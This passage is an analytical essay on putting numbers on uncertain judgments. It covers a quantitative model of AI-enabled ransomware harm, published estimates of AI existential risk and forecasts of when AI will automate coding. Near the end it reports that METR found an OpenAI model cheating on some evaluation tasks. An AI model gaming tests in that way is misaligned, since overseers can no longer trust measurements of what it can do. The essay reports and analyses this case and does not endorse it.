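The plain sentence got readers' attention, but it reduced their trust more than the range did. This gives an analyst who wants to be believed a reason to prefer a range. A range works well for unemployment because statisticians can calculate it from a survey. An analyst estimating the strength of enemy air defences in ten years has to guess both the figure and the range. A loss rate of "5 per cent (range 3 to 8)" looks like a measurement with a margin of error, and readers may trust it more than the bare figure, though both are guesses.

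### From a survey to a budget

A survey shows how people react when they read a short text alone and have nothing to gain from the answer. In a ministry, most readers of a study want a particular outcome, have staff who can attack an unwelcome figure, and see the same figures year after year. Officials may also use a number that does not impress them because it helps them justify a decision to someone else. These experiments would not detect that, or the effect of a rule that only numerical arguments count. Officers said McNamara's analysts had displaced them through such a rule.

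Real decisions also involve conflicting estimates. Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that he was in the compound at 60 per cent, while other analysts said 40, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation". He seems to have taken the numbers as a sign of how little anyone knew, and he ordered the raid anyway. This fits the finding that percentages do not overawe people, but he was speaking a week after the raid succeeded.

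A researcher would struggle to tell whether numbers had made a ministry's decisions worse. Researchers can check whether Russia's economy grew in 2014, but Friedman (2025) notes that the line between success and failure in national security is often subjective. That line would be especially hard to draw for a missile force that the country never had to use.

The experiments are still good evidence against the broadest form of the charge, that putting a judgment in numbers reliably makes people believe it or act on it. A better test of the narrower charge, that numbers hide the judgment behind them, would give officials on a military course one of two versions of a real procurement study. Both versions would have the same results, but one would show only the final scores and the other would also label every guess behind them. The officials could question the study's authors before dividing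 a fixed budget. If those who saw only the scores asked fewer questions and followed the recommendation more often, the missing labels would be the likely reason.

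## A model of AI-enabled cyber risk, step by step

One recent attempt to measure the danger from AI systems resembles a procurement study, except that most of its guesses are labelled as guesses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much harm computer criminals and hostile states do each year, and how much more they would do with help from AI. The lead authors work at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that studies AI risk management, and some of the others work at RAND, Cisco and the Alan Turing Institute. They built a quantitative AI risk model, which combines estimates into a probability or an expected amount of harm from AI systems.

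### Four numbers multiplied together

For each kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is

number of actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success.

The paper works through one case in full. Gangs extort money from small and medium-sized companies by encrypting their files and threatening to publish stolen data. Before AI gives anyone significant help, the model has 10 gangs making 200 attempts each. Of these attempts 6.4 per cent succeed, and each success costs about $0.8 million:

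10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

An attack succeeds only if every required step succeeds, so the model multiplies the probabilities of the steps. This is correct as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already worked, and the experts received that instruction. But it makes the answer very sensitive to small differences of opinion. If an attack needs ten steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that all ten work is

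0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

At 80 per cent each, it is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

Someone who puts each step at 80 per cent instead of 90 therefore cuts the expected harm by more than two thirds, and few people could say from experience which figure was right. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. With five steps at 90 per cent and five at 80, the result is 19 per cent. But a person who is cautious about one step will probably be cautious about the others.

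The ransomware case has nine steps that can fail, with most likely values between 50 and 90 per cent. Each estimate also has a range, which for one step is 20 to 90 per cent. A Monte Carlo simulation combines the ranges by drawing a value for every input, multiplying the values, and repeating this many times. All the values in a single run come from the same expert, so a cautious expert's caution affects every input in that run.

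### Where the ten gangs came from

Stockfisch needed technical reports and some persistence to trace a firepower score back to a goat, but anyone can trace the figure of ten gangs in a few minutes because an appendix gives the reasoning behind it.

Many gangs rent their software from a supplier. Murray and colleagues assume that the three largest suppliers have 150 customers each and that five others have 50 each, which makes 700. They assume that a third of these customers are gangs of about ten people, and round the result to 200. Of those gangs, they suppose that 40 per cent pursue companies of the right size, that 40 per cent of these use both forms of extortion, and that 29 per cent of the remainder break in by the route the scenario covers:

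200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29 ≈ 9,

which they round to 10.

The second 40 per cent is the weakest of these figures. The appendix calls the evidence "rather unclear" and uses the statistic that was easiest to apply. Other sources it lists found that criminals stole data in 83 to 96 per cent of ransomware cases, but did not establish how often the criminals also encrypted the files. If the right figure were 80 per cent, the number of gangs and the expected harm would both double.

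The figure of 200 attempts is a compromise between three calculations. An estimate of how much work ten people can do gave 150. Records of successful attacks gave 350, and a guess at how often a gang must succeed to stay motivated gave 400. The last two calculations assume that about 10 per cent of attempts succeed, but the model's own figure is 6.4 per cent. At that rate, they would give about 550 and 625.

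The calculation from past attacks is also uncertain because some of the records count successes per "affiliate", which can mean either a gang or one person. Murray and colleagues took three or four successes a year as the figure for one person and multiplied by ten. If that figure described a whole gang, the model's success rate would imply about 55 attempts a year instead of 550. The published range of 75 to 500 narrowly excludes both numbers.

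A guess about ransoms looks just as bold but affects the estimate much less. The appendix starts from a reported average payment of $106,000 and multiplies it by about five, the ratio of the mean to the median ransom demand in an earlier survey. But the model assumes that only 30 per cent of victims pay, and most of the damage is the $650,000 cost of recovery. Without the multiplication, the damage per attack would be about $680,000 instead of $815,000, a fall of 16 per cent.

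The appendix also compares the model's result with outside data. The model implies that each gang member brings in about $210,000 a year before expenses. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the trade brought in that much, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million that one firm reported for 2024. This is a reasonable check on a gang's income, but it could not have revealed an error in the number of gangs, because the total for 3,000 people doesn't depend on that number.

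### Nine scenarios and one unit of harm

The companion paper on method, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), counts 560 possible scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. The cyber paper models nine, ranging from an amateur who tampers with a company's invoices to a state that steals missile designs. They include ransomware, attacks on power companies and attempts to overwhelm a bank's website.

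Murray and colleagues consulted four cybersecurity experts on the list. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, removed unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, and kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to give attackers appreciable help. This was a sensible use of limited time. The main result is that AI at the level of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, but this doesn't show how often AI increases harm in general, because they chose scenarios where they expected it to help attackers. The nine scenarios also don't add up to the world's total cyber risk, as the paper acknowledges.

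The model measures all harm in US dollars. Murray and colleagues say that attacks can also cause psychological and physical harm, and even deaths, but they chose economic harm for simplicity and consistency. Schlesinger had warned that analysts could express objectives in money only by making rather arbitrary judgments. The paper's own examples show this difficulty. In one of the power-grid scenarios, an outage spreads to hospitals. One precedent for the data-theft scenario is the breach at Vastaamo, after which a hacker blackmailed therapy patients. A cost estimate can include the clinic's lost business and the ransom, but leaves out patients' distress at learning that a stranger had read their therapists' notes.

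The choice of unit matters because the paper is meant to help defenders decide which threats to tackle first. A ranking by dollar losses could put many ransomware attacks on small firms ahead of a rare blackout that kills people. A health ministry might reasonably prefer the opposite order. The value judgment is easy to see in the paper, but the ministry would find no reminder of it in a chart of expected losses.

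Expected harm is also the same for a certain loss of $100 million and a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 billion. Murray and colleagues point out that some decision-makers would rather know the probability that harm will exceed a given amount. They add that their method probably handles rare catastrophes poorly, since it relies on experts to allow for such events when estimating averages.

### From a test score to a crime

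To estimate what AI adds, the model measures AI's abilities with two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Cybench contains 40 exercises of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench draws on real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For each step of an attack, experts estimated how likely criminals were to succeed if they had an AI that could solve a particular benchmark problem and every easier one.

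No data connect a benchmark score to a gang's success, so the answers are judgments, and some require inferring a lot from a score. The model uses Cybench to predict how large a ransom victims will pay, although, according to the appendix, payments are probably not closely related to either benchmark. Neither benchmark measures skill at deceiving people, yet the scenario in which AI of late 2025 added most to the harm relies on deceptive emails.

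The model also has to convert real test results into its imaginary AI. BountyBench has no official order of difficulty, so a language model ranked 47 problems and a cybersecurity expert checked part of the ranking. An OpenAI coding agent had solved the problems ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The procedure adds these ranks together, which gives 113, and then counts up from the easiest problem for as long as the running total stays within that sum:

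1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105.

It therefore treats the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest problems and nothing harder. The agent had solved only two of those 14, along with three problems that were supposed to be far beyond it. The experts were estimating the effect of an AI that solves problems in order of difficulty, which this agent did not do.

These capability levels are from October 2025 and are out of date because developers have since released much stronger systems. The Cybench result came from Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55 per cent of the problems it attempted. Even at the time, the BountyBench results left out newer models, and the paper warned that this probably made its estimate of the danger too low. The design partly allows for progress because it includes estimates for an AI that can solve even the hardest problems selected from each benchmark. Readers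 can use the estimates for higher capability levels as scores rise, provided they trust the experts' judgments about systems that did not yet exist.

Two other assumptions probably push the estimates up. The model assumes that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI, as if its safeguards did not work, and that defenders do not respond with AI of their own. But it also leaves out entirely new kinds of attack. It is hard to say which of these errors is largest, so readers cannot simply treat the results as an upper or lower limit.

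### Nine experts and five personas

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine completed a modified Delphi study of the ransomware scenario, which had two rounds of estimates with an online workshop in between. In each round, each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten inputs at each of five levels of AI ability. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay within that range.

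This is a demanding task, and some experts seemed to struggle with it. One gave a value for AI-assisted criminals that was a third of the value without AI, apparently because he or she had overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer for an input at all five levels of ability, which may have been careless or may have reflected a considered opinion that the benchmark was irrelevant to that input. In the workshop, many experts said they found it hard to use the benchmark to estimate a gang's success in negotiating a ransom.

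The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of gangs. Some thought AI would bring in few newcomers because the main obstacle was winning the trust of a software supplier, not technical skill. One supplier had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected new gangs to manage without a supplier by adapting old software. The disagreement was about how criminals do business, so a test of programming skill can't resolve it.

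Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only this one scenario. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues got the estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that had supplied the Cybench score. They instructed it to answer as each of five invented specialists, including a malware engineer, a former intelligence analyst and a network defender with ten years' experience. One cybersecurity expert then checked all of its estimates for implausible values.

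They tested the simulated experts by having them repeat the ransomware study. On average, their probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' and never differed by more than 15 per cent. Their quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Because the model multiplies its inputs, differences of that size grow quickly. If two quantities are each 70 per cent lower, the total becomes

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

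of what it was, or about an eleventh. The increase in total harm that the human experts expected could indeed be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' figure. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. But a report that mentioned only the probabilities would have made the substitute look very good.

The five personas also agreed with one another more than the nine people did. That agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because all five were the same language model. Their descriptions may also have influenced the answers. The network defender's description specified "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities", which would tend to lower the numbers, though only for that persona. A second round usually improves the estimates in human Delphi studies, but it made no significant difference for the personas, so Murray and colleagues dropped it.

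Some of the simulated answers were inconsistent. The instructions stated that an AI able to solve a hard problem could also solve all the easier ones, so it should never be less useful to criminals than a weaker AI. For some inputs, the language model still gave the stronger AI a lower value than the weaker one.

The way it expressed uncertainty may also have produced a misleading result. In two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state, expected harm fell when attackers gained access to AI of late 2025. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The language model argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. It also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates had. For quantities, the model calculates an average as

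(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

Suppose the original estimate is 10 gangs, with limits of 1 and 40. The average is 13.5. If the language model's most likely number is also 10 but its limits are 5 and 15, the average drops to 10. Expected harm falls by about a quarter, even though the most likely number of gangs has not changed.

For ransomware against smaller companies, the simulated experts' most likely total with late-2025 AI was about $103 million a year. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier $102 million, which comes from multiplying single values. The 5th and 95th percentiles were about $9 million and $1.7 billion, a nearly 200-fold range. For an AI that could solve the hardest selected problems, the most likely total rose to $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. The two ranges mostly overlap, and the human experts were even less certain.

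### The case for publishing the numbers

Murray and colleagues argue that detailed numbers let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree", which a verbal assessment cannot do. Their own study supports this. In its comparison between people and personas, quantities caused most of the disagreement and probabilities caused little. Finding out how many gangs there are would therefore improve the model more than refining the chances of each step.

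The methodology paper adds that a numerical prediction is easier to prove wrong than a verbal one. This is a good argument when someone counts the outcomes, but companies often conceal attacks and criminals do not report their failures, so a tenfold rise in one type of attack might be hard to distinguish from better reporting.

Murray and colleagues also point to industries that already set numerical limits on risk. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can test components and study a long record of flights. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop their methods, and they present their own estimates as a first step.

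The method has passed one small test. Before sending a baseline model to a reviewer, its builders falsified three of the twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three, so he was not simply approving what he received. However, a reviewer who catches only 60 per cent of such errors would still catch all three about one time in five. The test also covered only the baseline, not the effect of AI, about which a reviewer has much less information.

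The cyber paper advises readers not to base decisions on its exact figures for now, but suggests that the results may still be useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks deserve attention first. Comparisons are safer than the dollar totals, but they can also be wrong. If the language model had made every total too low by the same factor, the order of the scenarios would not change. However, in the one case where anyone could check, the model's estimates were too low mainly for quantities. It may therefore understate scenarios in which AI lets criminals attack more often, relative to those in which AI makes each attack more likely to work. The paper reports that attempts per actor were not the largest source of change in any scenario, which could reflect either how crime works or how the language model makes estimates.

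A coarser format might suit the evidence better. The methodology paper describes a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues to place risks in broad bands instead of giving precise probabilities. A reader who sees that a risk lies between $10 million and $1 billion is unlikely to argue about whether it is $102 million or $103 million. However, a band can hide a real change, such as the number of gangs doubling.

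### Whether anyone relies on such estimates

It is not yet clear whether any regulator or AI developer has based a decision on estimates like these. According to the methodology paper, developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for what an AI system can do, rather than for expected harm, and require precautions when a system reaches them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also begun to use safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. A safety case can include a numerical estimate of risk but does not have to.

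The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages modelling more, asking companies that sign it to model the most serious risks and estimate their probability and severity. But the estimates can be in words or numbers, so a company can comply without producing a figure like $102 million.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the use of established risk methods for the most advanced AI systems was still fairly limited. They also reported a lack of stable scientific consensus, which they attributed to rapid technical change. One co-author had also worked on the cyber model, so their view is not fully independent, but a supporter of such methods would have had little reason to understate their success.

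There is thus little evidence so far about whether officials who use the numbers will also see the caveats. The two papers suggest how caveats could get lost. The full cyber report has a long section on its limitations and twice warns against using the figures directly for decisions. Its abstract mentions significant uncertainty but omits that warning, and does not say that human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios. The abstract also says that AI systematically increases attackers' "target reach", meaning their ability to take on larger or better-defended victims. In the body of the report, the ransomware scenarios show no clear increase, and the results for power companies are mixed.

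The methodology paper's abstract describes the method as "validated through extensive application" to cyber attacks. The cyber paper, which reports that application, states that its findings need further validation before anyone uses them directly in decisions. Both statements can be true, because a method can be workable before its results are reliable, but an official who read only the first would probably trust the numbers more than the people who produced them do.

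## Probabilities of AI catastrophe and forecasts of arrival dates

No AI system has wiped out humanity or permanently taken power from it, so anyone who puts a probability on such an event has even less to go on than the experts behind the cyber model, who had some records of ransomware gangs. People still publish these probabilities, along with forecasts of the year when AI will be able to replace the engineers who build it. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor said that forecasters were laundering speculation "through pseudo-quantification", a charge similar to the one Ida Hoos made against systems analysis.

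They objected only to governments relying on the numbers, not to such forecasts as academic work or as a help to private companies. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly owes them an explanation, and citing a forecaster's estimate of 10 per cent does not provide one. They therefore asked what could justify the number to a sceptic.

### What could justify the number

Most estimates of risk come from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a "reference class". For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor thought none of these helped anyone judge whether engineers would build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They granted that no event has a single correct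 reference class, so extinction by AI differs from car accidents in degree, not in kind.

A good theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but scientists can extrapolate to large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. No comparable theory covers AI. Extrapolation can be fragile even with plenty of data. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal extended the trend from a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks far beyond the deadliest of them, to one that would kill everyone. This gave a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists would cause human extinction within fifty years. A very slight downward curve in the trend could make the estimate a thousand times lower, and titotal advised readers not to take it very seriously.

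Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can offer only judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute collected such judgments in late 2022, in a tournament whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Some were AI experts, and others were "superforecasters", who are skilled at predicting events such as elections and wars. Narayanan and Kapoor cited both groups' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

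| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

These figures are older than most of the AI systems in use today, and the same people might answer differently now, but their disagreement may persist. The medians differ by a factor of eight, and few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. In another survey, which titotal reproduced, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from one in ten to one in 100 billion.

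The wording of the question can matter even more than who answers it. The institute also asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2 per cent. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, it first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked people to fill in "1 in X". The median became 1 in 30 million. The first answer is higher by a factor of

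0.02 × 30,000,000 = 600,000.

Titotal thinks people anchored on whatever kind of number the question suggested. The examples may have pushed the second answer down, but the percentage format may have pushed the first one up, because people rarely use percentages for anything below 1 per cent. Experts might be less easily swayed than graduates, though they too usually give their estimates as percentages.

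### Telling a good forecaster from a cautious one

A forecaster who cannot explain an estimate might still earn trust through a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor used a thought experiment to argue that such a record does not justify trust in forecasts of very rare events. In it, forecasters F and G each predict a different set of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, so he would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000.

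G's habit hardly affects his record. The two methods differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Averaged over all events, G's Brier score is worse by

0.01³ ÷ 3 ≈ 0.0000003.

Luck moves the score on a single event by roughly 0.3, and the average score over N events by roughly 0.3 ÷ √N. N must be around a trillion before that effect is as small as G's disadvantage. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that N must be around a hundred million under another common rule, which scores the logarithm of the probability.

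These enormous numbers depend on F and G predicting different events. If both predicted the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, because a surprise would hurt both scores almost equally. About 80,000 forecasts would then be enough, some 800 of them for events with a true probability below 1 per cent. Someone who looked only at G's lowest forecasts could catch him sooner. If he gave 1 per cent to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happened, he would have some explaining to do, since the chance of that is

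0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

So a few hundred suitable cases can reveal a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. It is harder to find cases similar enough to human extinction that skill at forecasting them implies skill at forecasting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor write that nobody would believe a forecaster who announced that aliens were about to land just because he was good at predicting elections.

They also suspected that the published numbers were too high. Under the usual scoring rules, a forecaster who cannot decide between 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent does best by reporting the average, about 0.5 per cent, which is half the higher figure but fifty times the lower one. They left aside reasons why forecasters might guess too low because, they argued, people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof.

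Modesty can also make an estimate too high. Titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next fifty years. The friend knows little about volcanoes and doesn't want to sound overconfident, so he says 5 per cent. Titotal puts the scientific estimate at about 1 in 14,000, so the friend's answer is about 700 times too high. The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* nevertheless argues that reasonable uncertainty should leave at least a 1 per cent chance of superintelligent AI within five years. That figure may well be too low, but the speed of AI progress would be a better argument for it than uncertainty alone, which would equally justify the friend's 5 per cent for Yellowstone.

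### What numbers allow, and what refusing them implies

Defenders of forecasting reply that people can hold forecasters to account when they give a number. In December 2021, users of Metaculus, a site that collects and scores predictions, put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 per cent. They raised it to 45 per cent by late January and 70 per cent by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Two weeks before the invasion, Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine".

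Nobody can score a forecast of extinction this way. But the forecasters also predict nearer events, such as how well AI will do on a given test, and one who is constantly surprised by the results deserves less trust on other forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of such milestones, though they doubt that test scores are a good guide to AI's effects on the world.

Numbers also expose inconsistencies. Suppose an official puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and the chance that attackers using AI will black out the national power grid at 1 per cent. He adds that a blackout would raise his estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. Then the chance of a blackout followed by a catastrophe is already

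0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000,

which is ten times his total for all catastrophes. He has to change at least one of the three numbers. If he had called a catastrophe "very unlikely" and said that a blackout "would worry" him, nobody could have caught the mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor wanted policies that would help even if the danger from AI was negligible. A reader who commented on their essay objected that the danger could also be high, and asked whether policies should not help in that case too. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that restricting AI development was unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, which is a judgment about the risk even though it contains no number. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, similarly points out that people's actions often express "bets" about the future even when they make no forecast. Hitch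 and McKean had said much the same about budgets and values.

An invented example shows what such a bet might be. A restriction on AI would cost $10 billion and reduce the probability of a catastrophe, *p*, by a tenth. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the restriction is worth its price when

*p* × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $10 billion,

which means when *p* is above 0.1 per cent. An official who rejects the restriction because he distrusts all such probabilities acts as he would if he were sure that *p* was below 0.1 per cent. The experts and superforecasters of 2022 disagreed by a factor of eight, but both medians would support the restriction.

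However, the example makes assumptions that favor the defenders. The reduction of a tenth is as much a guess as *p*, and if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the danger, no value of *p* justifies imposing them. The cost assigned to the catastrophe is a value choice. Someone who counts all the people who might ever be born can make almost any *p* large enough to justify restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else.

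### Six premises and one product

Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, broke his estimate into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that is very capable, makes plans and understands how power works, at a feasible cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
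| It is much harder to build such AI so that it will not seek power in unintended ways than to build a dangerous version that still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

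The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

As with the cyber model, anyone who disagrees can identify the step they dispute. A reader who expects people to regain control after a trillion-dollar disaster might lower the fifth probability from 40 to 10 per cent, which would reduce the total to about 1.3 per cent.

Multiplying many steps has its own dangers. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, on the assumption that he had an even chance of surviving each of six stages:

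0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016.

Trump won, and Silver later acknowledged that his reasoning had been wrong. Titotal thinks the most likely mistake was to treat the stages as independent, when a candidate who passes one is more likely to pass the next. Carlsmith warned of the same problem, noting that people may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and that adding premises tends to lower the product. He therefore recast his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is a weak check, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

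Carlsmith called his estimate unstable and subjective. Using low and high values for the premises gave overall probabilities from about 1 to 40 per cent, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent "depending on my mood". Few of McNamara's analysts probably admitted to him that their missile estimates were this unstable.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 per cent. He put the new total at the head of the report but left the old probabilities for the premises in place. Doubling either the third or the fifth probability would bring the total to about 10 per cent. The first change would be a reason to spend more on making AI safe to begin with, and the second a reason to spend more on stopping systems that have already gone wrong. A reader cannot tell from the new total which change Carlsmith had in mind, if either.

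### One set of answers, several averages

Combining people's estimates requires another judgment. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 10 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent. The arithmetic mean is

(10 + 0.1) ÷ 2 ≈ 5 per cent.

The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is

√(0.10 × 0.001) = 0.01, or 1 per cent.

The right way to combine the forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If one of them is correct, and each is equally likely to be, the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, and a government deciding how much to spend on prevention should use that figure. If both forecasts are rough estimates of the same true value, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, 1 per cent is probably the better estimate. A minister told only that "the average forecast is 1 per cent" won't know that somebody chose between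 these explanations.

Alex Bates, a health economist, made this choice in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay he entered for a competition on the future of AI. He put a version of Carlsmith's questions to 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, asking them to assume that someone had invented artificial general intelligence (AGI). Multiplying the average answers gave

0.972 × 0.728 × 0.625 × 0.851 × 0.570 × 0.872 ≈ 0.187,

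or 18.7 per cent. Bates thought this ignored how widely the answers varied. He ran 5,000 rounds of a Monte Carlo simulation which, unlike the cyber model's, took each answer from a randomly chosen person. About half of the results were below 3 per cent, while about one in twenty was 50 per cent or higher. Low results were common because one low answer makes the whole product low, and a high answer to another question cannot make up for it, since no probability exceeds 100 per cent. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6 per cent.

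The arithmetic mean of the same results was nearly 10 per cent. The original 18.7 per cent was higher because Bates had averaged the answers to each question with a formula that gives extra weight to people who are almost certain. The 42 people's answers therefore give a headline figure of 18.7, about 10 or 1.6 per cent, depending on the method of averaging.

Picking the answer to each step at random also combines answers from people who disagree. Suppose an optimist gives 10 per cent to each of two steps and a pessimist gives 90 per cent to each. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of 1 and 81 per cent, with an arithmetic mean of 41 per cent. If a computer mixes their answers, the possible totals are 1, 9, 9 and 81 per cent, and the mean drops to 25 per cent. Neither person holds the views behind the two 9 per cent totals. Bates admitted that his method was "incredibly brittle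 to correlated parameters".

Bates also disclosed smaller adjustments, such as changing every answer of 0 per cent to 1 per cent and every answer of 100 per cent to 99 per cent. A single 0 could otherwise have made the geometric mean zero. He released his spreadsheet and asked readers not to put too much emphasis on the 1.6 per cent figure. His main finding was that low-risk results were more common than the average suggested. The simulation supports this as a description of its output, but whether the real world resembles that output depends on 42 people's opinions and on the assumption that their answers are unrelated.

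### Forecasting the automated coder

Forecasts of dates have an advantage over forecasts of extinction because people will be alive to check them. The AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, predicts when an AI company will have an "automated coder", meaning that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. The group had published its forecasting model only three months before.

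The first reason the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lists for the change is a switch to version 1.1 of the data from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. The model uses METR's measurements of AI "time horizons". An AI's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that the AI completes half the time. It does not measure how long the AI itself can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

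A much simpler model than the group's shows where the judgments come in. Suppose AI can now complete 16-hour tasks, its horizon doubles every four months, and an automated coder would need to complete tasks of 2,000 hours, about one working year. Getting there takes

log₂(2,000 ÷ 16) ≈ 7 doublings,

or 28 months. The table also shows what happens if the coder needs to complete 10,000-hour tasks, or if each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last.

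| | 2,000-hour tasks needed | 10,000-hour tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4 months | 28 months | 37 months |
| Each doubling is 10% quicker than the last | 21 months | 25 months |

METR can measure how long a task AI can complete now and how quickly that length has been doubling. But the forecaster has to judge how long a task AI must be able to complete before a company would give up its engineers, because that can't be measured. They must also judge whether progress will speed up, and this can affect the forecast more than the data do. Under the assumptions in the table's second row, infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months, so the model predicts that AI will be able to complete a task of any length by then.

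Critics made a similar complaint about the timeline model for AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in 2025. Titotal and others criticised the model that year, and some critics thought its basic assumptions largely fixed the answer before anyone chose parameter values. If so, running the model thousands of times with slightly different parameters would produce a range of dates that left out most of the uncertainty. The defence, as with the Pentagon's models, is that publishing the assumptions lets anyone dispute them.

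The AI Futures Project reported in August 2026 that its dates had become slightly earlier and that it felt somewhat more confident, because its model and evidence had improved. When a reader asked whether another year of data should narrow the model's uncertainty, the group answered that on average it should, but that the range could widen if progress looked slower, because the forecast would then spread over more years. A commenter on one copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* compared his dates with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then rechecked his numbers and corrected himself. He added that his views "aren't that stable on reflection", information that rarely accompanies a published median.

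A predicted date is also easier to test if the forecaster defines the event. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates that prediction precisely enough to be tested. The article puts the chance at around 6 per cent but gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all. If no such AI appears by then, that will count against Anthropic's forecast but provide little evidence about whether 6 per cent was the right estimate, because someone who had said 1 or 20 per cent would also have expected that outcome.

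### Three scores for one AI system

Even the starting point of such a forecast can depend on a judgment. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated on some of the tasks, and calculated the model's time horizon in three ways (METR, 2026).

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
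| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond the tests' reliable range |

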